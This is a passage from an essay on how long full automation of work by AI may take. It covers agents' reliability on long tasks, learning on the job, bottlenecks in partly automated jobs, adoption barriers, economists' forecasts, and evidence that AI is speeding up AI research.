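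The same mixture makes it hard to tell whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. Overall success would be 73% at one hour, 45% at four and 36% at eight. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall with length because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve alone can't show that the failure rate falls within a task, which undercuts Ord's reason for changing his mind.

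Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether an agent fails by chance or fails the same tasks every time. Two attempts both succeed 25% of the time if the agent has a 50% chance on every task of some length, but 50% of the time if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no model whose failure rate clearly falls as a task goes on. For the five leading models in the older data release, the results favour a rising rate. In the newer release, that finding disappears if Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed on people. The method also assumes things the data can't confirm, such as that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. A rising rate could mean that agents' errors compound, or just that long tasks are harder for them than the human times suggest.

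### Catching mistakes along the way

Unsupervised workers rarely get everything right at the first attempt, but they notice and fix their mistakes. Ord pointed out in 2025 that people's success rate on METR's tasks fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would imply. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where his model predicts 6%. People may be better at recovering from errors, or the human sample may have mixed strong and weak performers, which would produce the same pattern.

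Catching and redoing failed work can greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing a long job. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has an 18% chance of completing a 40-hour week of work. If someone checks every hour's work and has the agent redo a failed hour once, the chance rises to 93%, because an hour fails 4.2% of the time on the first attempt but only 0.18% of the time on both. If the checker notices only four out of five failures, the chance is 67%.

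So an agent could complete long tasks well before its 99% horizon reaches that length, if something catches its mistakes. Whether the work then counts as automated depends on whether a person has to catch them. Programmers can write automated tests for much of what they build, and the agent can run those tests itself, but there is no such test for a marketing plan.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended its time-horizon work with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress has continued on tasks that software can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were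 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that judges arguments poorly will presumably struggle to judge its own plans, though two examples don't prove much about judgment in general.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's tasks imply. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. The shorter horizons are good evidence, because real work is messier than a test. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because staff may give harder work to better models, which would make progress look slow even if it wasn't.

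Horizons also differ between kinds of work. Earlier METR research found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, a gap of five to seven doublings. If both improve at the four-month pace, computer use will reach a given horizon 21 to 27 months after software does, in addition to the wait for reliability. The gap may have shrunk since that research, because computer use has improved a lot. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, as reported by Anthropic.

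### Single deliverables and whole projects

Two tests from late 2025 use real paid work from many occupations, and their results looked almost contradictory.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and also completed them. A typical task takes them about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

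The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took a person 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. The agent receives the brief and the client's files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the first results, Manus, met this standard on six projects (2.5%). By early 2026 the best score had risen only to about 4%. Several generations of models have come out since the early-2026 results on both tests, so those scores probably understate what AI can do now.

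Length explains only part of the difference. If we treat Opus 4.1's result on GDPval as roughly a 50% chance of success on a seven-hour task, Ord's model gives it a 32% chance on an 11.5-hour project. Half of the freelance projects are shorter than that, so it should have completed at least 16% of the total. No agent completed close to that share.

The type of work probably matters more. GDPval's deliverables are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well, while many of the freelance projects call for video, sound or 3D design. An agent has to look at a rendered building from several angles to see that a wall has moved between two views. In the first results, many of the agents' submissions were incomplete or included files that didn't open, which a person would have noticed by looking at the work before sending it.

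GDPval also gives the model much more help, because somebody has already decided what document is needed, gathered the background material and written clear instructions. The model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. In many jobs, working out what the client wants is a large part of the work. Comparing the model's work with one expert's version also doesn't measure how often the model's work is acceptable. A model that wins 83% of comparisons could still produce something disastrous in some of the others, or it could narrowly lose many of them with work that any client would accept.

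The freelance projects are closer to what an unsupervised worker does, but they still have a fixed brief and an end. A freelancer can also do a project for a new client without much of the knowledge about the company that most employees need.

### Learning on the job

METR designs its tasks to be fair to someone with no background knowledge, so it compares its horizons to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do. Someone who has worked on a project for years may be much faster. If they work five times as fast as a newcomer, a model with a 16-hour horizon can do only what they do in about three hours. The model also may not catch up over the following months, as a newcomer would.

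In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this the centre of his case against very early dates for AGI. He had spent a long time trying to get language models to edit transcripts and pick out clips for his show, and thought they did a mediocre job. A mediocre new employee would have improved with feedback, but the models made the same mistakes in the next session. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first wrong note and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong, which he argued would never teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

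Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up missing receipts. His date for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does was four years later, in 2032.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work, told Patel in October 2025 that agents able to work like an employee were about a decade away. One of his several reasons was that models lack continual learning. He compared what a model learned in training to a hazy memory and the text in front of it to working memory, but said it has nothing like the process by which people turn a day's experience into lasting knowledge. He also expected each additional nine of reliability to take about the same amount of work, as it had at Tesla. Ord's model has the same feature, although a fixed amount of work can take less time as AI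 companies grow.

One reply is that a model doesn't need to learn if it can reread everything. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens of text, or roughly 750,000 English words. That is about six weeks of work for an employee who reads, hears and writes 25,000 relevant words a day. Rereading all of it costs 20 cents at the prices TecAdmin lists, if the system has processed it recently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview with Patel that broad training and long contexts might get AI most of the way without continual learning.

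Six weeks is a short time in most jobs, though, and much of what people learn at work is never written down. Models also can't necessarily use the text they are given. In February 2026, researchers from Tencent and Fudan University published CL-bench, which gives models problems that depend on new material, such as an invented legal system or an unfamiliar manual. Ten leading models solved 17% of the problems on average, and the best solved 24%. The scoring was strict, since one missed requirement meant failure, and these models are now old. But the result casts doubt on whether long contexts alone would be enough.

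A long record can even make a model less accurate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2026) found that models make more errors when the text they are working from contains their own earlier errors. Larger models did no better, but models that reason before answering largely avoided the problem.

Developers can also have an agent keep notes and load only the relevant ones. This works well for facts and preferences, such as a client's dislike of phone calls. It works less well for skills, and somebody has to decide what to write down. Patel complained that a coding agent would undo a hard-won improvement they had made together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

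The remaining option is to keep training the model on what happens in use. The coding company Cursor has done this since 2025 for a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It trains the model on whether programmers accept the suggestions, and releases updated versions several times a day. Accepting a suggestion takes a second, so Cursor gets a lot of feedback. But a company may wait a year to learn whether a new pricing strategy was right. Many customers also won't let an AI company train on their internal documents.

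Training on new material tends to damage what a model already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., January 2026) reports a partial remedy. The researchers show a model an expert's example, then use its improved answers to train the same model to do without the example. Because the model learns from text in its own style rather than the expert's, its other abilities suffer less than under ordinary training. In the experiments, one model learned several skills in succession without losing the earlier ones. The method worked better in larger models, which is encouraging, but the models learned only a few skills, and from prepared examples. A model learning in an office for a year would have nobody to label its examples, and some of the advice it received would be wrong.

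If somebody solves continual learning, the gap could close quickly. An employee's experience stays with that employee, but a model could combine what thousands of its copies learn in different workplaces. Patel made this point and thought such a system might become superintelligent without any further breakthrough. His later date therefore depends mostly on when continual learning starts to work, and much less on how long each job takes to learn.

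## Why automating most tasks leaves people in the work

Even AI that worked reliably for weeks and learned on the job would leave people employed if it could do only some of their tasks. A lawyer whose AI drafts a contract in a minute still has to find out what the client wants, negotiate with the other side and advise on whether to sign. None of these tasks can replace another, so the slowest one limits how quickly the job gets done.

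Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, describe this with a job made of two tasks. Output is

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of each task that workers complete. Ten drafted contracts and two successful negotiations make two deals. If a machine takes over the drafting, the lawyers can negotiate all day, so output rises, but it still depends on how fast they negotiate.

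Most London taxi drivers, for example, studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and navigation apps now offer the same knowledge for free. The apps automated the harder task but left driving to people, so millions of car owners could offer rides through Uber and Lyft, and taxi drivers' wages fell. Telephone operators' work, by contrast, was almost entirely connecting calls, so when automatic switches took over that task, an occupation that had employed more than 200,000 Americans nearly disappeared.

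### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose AI does a share f of the work s times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so it goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Here f is a share of working time before automation, so a task that takes half the week counts for much more than one that takes ten minutes.

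| Share of work AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 100 |

If AI makes 90% of a job five times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. However fast that 90% becomes, the whole job can't go more than 10 times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. For example, if everything in a 40-hour project except four hours of client meetings goes five times faster, the project shrinks to 11.2 hours, and the meetings take up more than a third of it.

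If AI is very fast, most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 90% increases the maximum speedup from 2x to 10x, and raising it to 99% increases the maximum to 100x. An economy could therefore have automated almost all its tasks and still produce far less than it would under full automation.

If checking AI's work on a task takes people a tenth of the time the task originally took, the 3.6 falls to 2.7 and the ceiling falls from 10 to 5.3.

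Similar reasoning applies to whole economies. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the US and UK economies, total output would rise by only 20%. The formula gives about 11%. Output would rise by 20% if customers bought twice as many manufactured goods, legal services and loans. It would rise by 11% if they wanted everything in the same proportions as before, because workers would then have to move to the sectors AI hasn't improved.

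The formula understates the gains from automation when one task can partly replace another. A law firm that can draft contracts at almost no cost might offer a standard contract at a low price and skip the negotiation. Some customers would accept that, and negotiation would no longer be a bottleneck for them. How much work remains for people depends partly on how far firms can redesign products to avoid the tasks that machines can't do.

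### When one weak step spoils the product

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which quality matters more than speed. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product takes n steps and qᵢ is the chance that step i goes well, the chance that the whole product works is

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a product takes ten steps to make and each succeeds 95% of the time, the product works only 60% of the time. If AI takes over nine of the steps and gets each right 99.9% of the time, the product works 94% of the time, and most of the remaining failures come from the step a person still does. Improving that step by one percentage point used to add 0.63 points to the product's success rate. Now the same improvement adds 0.99 points, so the firm has more reason to put its best people on that step.

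The worker also has more time for that step. Suppose she used to spend an hour on each of the ten steps and now spends all ten hours on the last one, and that her error rate falls in proportion, from 5% to 0.5%. Automating the first nine steps has then raised the success rate a machine needs to replace her on the tenth from 95% to 99.5%.

Whether this delays full automation depends on how full automation is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel compares AI with professionals by 2025 standards, so that standard is fixed. AI Impacts compares unaided machines with "human workers" but doesn't specify whether those workers can use AI. If they can, the standard rises as their AI tools improve.

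The model also explains why a firm would leave a step to people when AI is only mediocre at it. A machine that succeeded 80% of the time at one of the ten steps would cut the product's overall success rate by about a sixth. AI's success rate often varies widely between tasks in a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. But much work can tolerate a weak step. One weak slide doesn't ruin a presentation, so multiplying the steps' success rates would exaggerate the damage.

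### Evidence from software and science

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gives a more cautious estimate of AI's own effect, 1.46 times as many pull requests.

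The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Code review became the bottleneck, as the task model implies, but the company then handed much of it to AI as well. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that this did no harm. But if nobody understands the code any more, the company might take years to notice.

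Hao He did the work at Carnegie Mellon before he moved to Microsoft, and most of his co-authors are at Carnegie Mellon or Stanford. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Their study covers a single firm that didn't limit AI use, and the developers chose when to start using it. Two other statistical methods gave an effect of only 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The number of pull requests is also a weak measure of the code's value.

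Faster coding also doesn't speed up the delivery of finished software by the same amount. Suppose coding is a third of the work behind a new release, and AI makes it three times as fast while design, testing and coordination take as long as before. By the formula, the company could put out only about 1.3 times as many releases.

Scientists, too, stay involved after they hand a task to AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. That share is probably a poor measure of how much checking they did, because some follow-ups just develop an idea, and the chat doesn't show when a scientist checks a calculation on paper.

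A survey of 251 scientists in the same project had similar results. They thought AI let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast, but about 45% also had to spend time checking or correcting its answers, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report. All three authors work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. The paper has not been peer reviewed, software sorted the messages without human checks, and the scientists had signed up for a free ChatGPT plan, so they were presumably already keen on AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told reporters that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

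Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, from Anthropic's own data, that agents at the company spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person's input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. This growth is better evidence than the waiting time that human attention has become scarce, because an idle agent costs very little and an employee may sensibly start five and let four wait. But the growth could also mean that people are taking on larger projects.

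### What delays use once a machine can do the work

Price is the most obvious obstacle. In the two-task model of Agrawal and colleagues, a firm profits from automating the first task if

(1 − β)(1 − c) > w

Here w is the hourly wage, c is what the AI costs per unit of output, and β is the productivity the firm loses when one worker no longer handles both tasks. With a wage of 0.4, a loss of 30% and an AI cost of 0.2, the left side is 0.56 and the firm automates. If the AI cost is 0.5 instead, the left side is 0.35 and the firm keeps its workers, even though the AI does the task well. If the firm reorganised the work and cut the loss to 15%, the left side would be 0.425 and automating would pay even at an AI cost of 0.5.

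Reorganising is slow, partly because it needs the help of people who may lose by it. Anthropic interviewed staff at 58 organisations that use Claude, and TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* reports that the experts whose knowledge automation needed often resisted it when it was imposed from above. Some of the systems were fragile, and some firms abandoned them. About 11% of the organisations had slowed hiring, 6% had cut contractors and 2%, or roughly one organisation, had laid people off because of AI. Anthropic didn't interview firms that had tried Claude and dropped it, so the difficulties are probably more common than the study suggests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, describes open sabotage as well as quiet resistance.

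Law can keep a person in the job even when the machine is better at it. Many countries allow only a licensed doctor to sign a prescription. A hospital that couldn't insure itself against an AI's mistakes might employ someone to approve the AI's decisions, even if that person almost never changed one.

Some customers will also want a human priest, therapist or violinist no matter what AI can do, and that preference can keep people employed indefinitely. Workers who don't want to use AI can slow its adoption, but only for a while. In an Anthropic survey covered by The Decoder, about three-quarters of Americans rated AI at least as good as people at research, yet on most tasks a majority did not want it in their own jobs.

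These reasons matter to different forecasts:

| Why people stay in the work | Effect on when full automation is feasible | Effect on when firms use it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can't do the remaining tasks | Delay | Delay |
| People do the remaining steps better than before | Delay, if AI must beat people who have AI to help them | Delay |
| AI costs more to run than a worker | Delay, if the definition includes cost | Delay |
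| Firms have to reorganise | None | Delay |
| Law and liability | None directly | Delay |
| Customers prefer people | None under AI Impacts' definition, which sets such work aside | Delay, possibly for ever |

A respondent who followed AI Impacts' instructions would ignore the last three rows in estimating when full automation of labor will be feasible. But slow adoption can also delay feasibility, because AI companies learn from systems in use and pay for research out of sales. For example, a law that bans robots from hospitals also prevents their makers from collecting data there.

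### Whether diffusion has to be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their influential 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they distinguish between better AI methods, useful products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products. They think adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, so the largest economic effects would take decades even if the methods improved quickly. They expect particular caution where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, and they think human work will increasingly consist of directing and supervising AI.

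One reply is that this history concerns tools, which are useless until people learn to use them and rearrange their work around them. A factory owner who bought an electric motor had to redesign the factory. An AI that could do a whole job would be more like a new employee. It could read the company's files in an afternoon and take instructions in plain English, and the company would need to train it only once because it could copy the trained version as often as it liked. Competition would also push firms to adopt the AI, since those that refused would face rivals with much lower costs, including new firms with no old habits to change.

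Data from He and colleagues offer a little support for the point about new firms. In code repositories created since 2022, developers' output rose by about 44% when they adopted AI, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. If organisations follow the same pattern as repositories, new companies will gain more than established ones. But competition is much weaker in state schools, courts and public hospitals, which employ many people.

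The reply is persuasive for AI that can do whole jobs, but that is nearly full automation. AI that can do 80% of a job is still a tool, and someone has to decide who does the other 20%. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the years after strong machine intelligence arrives, and their critics may be right about the years after full automation becomes feasible. The economy could look surprisingly normal for most of the time between these two points, then change fast at the end.

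Recent adoption figures don't settle the dispute. The paper *AI Expectations and Outcomes* uses US Census Bureau surveys from 2023 to 2026 to compare how much businesses expected to use AI with how much they did. Adoption was at first slower than they expected, then briefly faster, and has lately been close to their forecasts. Businesses seem to have learned to predict their own use of AI tools, but we can infer little from that about how they would treat an AI that needed no supervision.

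### What economists and workers expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts that even very capable AI would leave most people in the labour force for decades. The study surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. In its "rapid" scenario, which is much like the one the LEAP panel read, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, it outperforms all paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

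If machines overtook people at most tasks by about 2030, economists expected US labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and annual economic growth to reach 3.5%. Experts as a whole also expected participation of 55%, which is nearly nine-tenths of today's rate. They attributed only about half of the fall to AI, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs. The rest comes mostly from an ageing population.

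The scenario covers most tasks, so the economists may think that the rest would keep people busy, or that new kinds of work would appear. Karger and colleagues also reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay adoption. Participation includes people who are looking for work, so a rate of 55% could include many unemployed people. Some respondents may not have fully accepted the scenario's premise. It's hard to see how an economy with AI this capable would grow no faster than the United States did after the Second World War, unless adoption were very slow or the bottlenecks were severe.

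In the small forecast described earlier, Metaculus users gave a far lower figure, predicting that 39.7% of Americans would be in work five years after AGI. Karger and colleagues found that their experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive.

Anthropic's survey points to a different source of disagreement between its staff and the public. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, but much less about what would follow. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults for the survey in August 2026, and that Anthropic questioned 1,334 of its own employees. On average, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their current work by 2030, while US workers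 expected 28%. Sacher and colleagues found that the two groups see very similar links between the automation of their own work and unemployment in general.

Jobs explain some of the difference between Anthropic's staff and US workers. A larger share of US workers do manual or service work, and people in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the least, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. But US workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to take over only 33% of their work, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Those who use AI regularly expected 40%. Anthropic's staff have larger AI budgets and often try models before release, so they may know something others don't. They also work for a company whose value depends on AI improving quickly.

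People who already use AI heavily are more optimistic than the average worker. In another Anthropic survey, of about 9,700 Claude users, more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year (The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*). These users chose Claude and chose to answer, so they aren't a representative sample of the workforce.

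Applied to the expected shares, the formula gives upper limits on output. If AI did 28% of a worker's current hours instantly and perfectly, she could do at most 1.4 times as much work. At 75%, the limit is 4 times. Neither would make her redundant if there were enough extra work to do. Anthropic's staff seem to think there is, at least for now, since 95% of them told the company that its headcount would grow within a year. But most of them expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected about 8% or less. The economist Luis Garicano points out in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* that the rate in November 2026 was 4.1%, half a point higher than when ChatGPT came out.

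## Whether AI that does AI research would close the gap quickly

AI's unreliability on long tasks, its poor learning on the job and the clumsiness of robots are all research problems, and strong machine intelligence may be good at research. If AI can do much of the work of an AI company's researchers, it can speed up progress on the abilities machines still lack, and better AI can then speed up progress further. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback in the 1960s, and its extreme form is called an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion can think the remaining tasks are very hard and still expect machines to master them within a few years.

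How quickly the gap between partial and full automation closes depends on how large it is and how fast AI improves. Forecasters often measure both in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute without any new chips. Suppose that AI able to do all cognitive work takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap takes four years to close. If AI that does AI research raises that growth to a hundredfold a year, the gap takes two years to close.

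### Davidson's estimate of the distance

The factor of 10,000 is Davidson's central guess in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measures the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough chips to run all the copies of the AI.

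Davidson's cognitive tasks include the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber interpreting what he sees under the sink, but not the physical part. His endpoint therefore falls short of full automation, which also requires capable robots.

Davidson guesses that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations, and training it to do 20% of them would take 10³², or 10,000 times fewer. He bases this factor on several weak clues. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which gives a factor of 300 × 300 = 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of only about 100. The factor could exceed 100,000 if AI can learn the first 20% of tasks by training on tasks that last a few seconds but must train on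 month-long tasks to master the hardest work. He considers any factor between 10 and 100,000,000 plausible.

It's hard to tell whether the period he forecast has started. He estimated that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, and the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is only a little over 1% of that. But revenue can lag far behind what AI could readily do, and customers may pay much less for AI than its work is worth.

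### How automation shortens the crossing

Effective compute in the largest training run is algorithmic efficiency times computation per dollar times dollars spent. Davidson estimated how fast human effort and investment alone would raise these three factors, then added AI that does a growing share of the research.

| Davidson's calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Human effort and investment only, simple version | 8 |
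| Human effort and investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| With AI automation, best-guess values | 5 |
| With AI automation, median of many simulations with varied values | 3 |

Both the 12-year and 5-year figures include the additional bottlenecks, so the difference between them is the effect of automation. The median falls further, to three years, partly because the simulations rule out some combinations of assumptions. For example, if AI that can do everything is easy to train, the distance to it can't be a factor of 100 million.

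The simulations had a median of three years but varied very widely. A tenth took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. After allowing for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept the same median but gave a 10% chance to more than 20 years.

A simple calculation shows where most of the speed-up comes from. Let x be the share of research work that AI can do instantly, so that by Amdahl's law research goes 1/(1 − x) times as fast as without AI. Suppose also that x rises steadily from 20% to 100% as effective compute multiplies. As a fraction of the time it would take without AI, the crossing takes

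(1/0.8) × ∫ (1 − x) dx from x = 0.2 to x = 1, which is 0.4

That turns 12 years into 4.8, close to Davidson's result. Going from 20% to 60% takes 3.6 of those years, and going from 60% to 100% takes only 1.2. The last tenth of the tasks takes less than a month, which is hard to believe. This result follows from assuming that research can speed up without limit and that the last tasks are no further apart than the first. Anyone who expects a long tail of hard tasks would reject the second assumption.

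Davidson allows for larger speed-ups than 1/(1 − x), because a lot of AI work on some tasks can partly make up for too little human work on others. On his best guess, automating half of the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. His model leaves out data as a separate constraint and delays between developing a system and using it, both of which would slow the crossing.

### From automated coder to top experts

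Davidson's model says little about which abilities come first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, instead predicts a sequence of milestones inside AI companies:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
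| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two definitions compare a company that has only AI with one that has only people. A company could prefer the AI and still benefit a lot from keeping some of the people, so neither milestone strictly means that human engineers or researchers have become useless. TED-AI is much closer to full automation, but it too covers only cognitive work.

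The project's forecast dates have moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

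One reason for the April change was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo now thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year of human work instead of three. If horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to a different measure, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. They estimate the uplift u, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, and assume that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals:

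u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1)·2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo set the current uplift u₀ at 2, the doubling time d at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The quantity u − 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That points to May 2028, almost the same as his April date.

The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. The date moves a year later, to May 2029, if the current uplift is 1.2, the top of a range from a METR study that METR thought too low. It moves to November 2027 if the doubling time is 3.5 months, a figure Lifland and his colleagues derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

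### How long between the steps

The group's forecasts of the time between these milestones are short. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI go from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same step would take from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to lengthen it, before counting any help from AI.

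Brendan Halstead's adjustments in August show that even the group is unsure how long the step from automated coder to TED-AI would take. In a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months, in case some stages of research have to happen one after another. In others he set a maximum of two, five or ten years, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip production.

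In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

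### The evidence behind the November forecasts

The largest reason for the change was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

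METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This answers an important doubt from the spring, when Todd thought it was too early to tell in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's Mythos model was then a single striking data point, and an unusually large training run might have explained it. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this could still explain the results from public models alone. METR also had results from unreleased models, which made the case for a sustained acceleration much stronger.

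There are good reasons to be careful with the figure of two. METR's measure relies on benchmarks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate progress at messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show others how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

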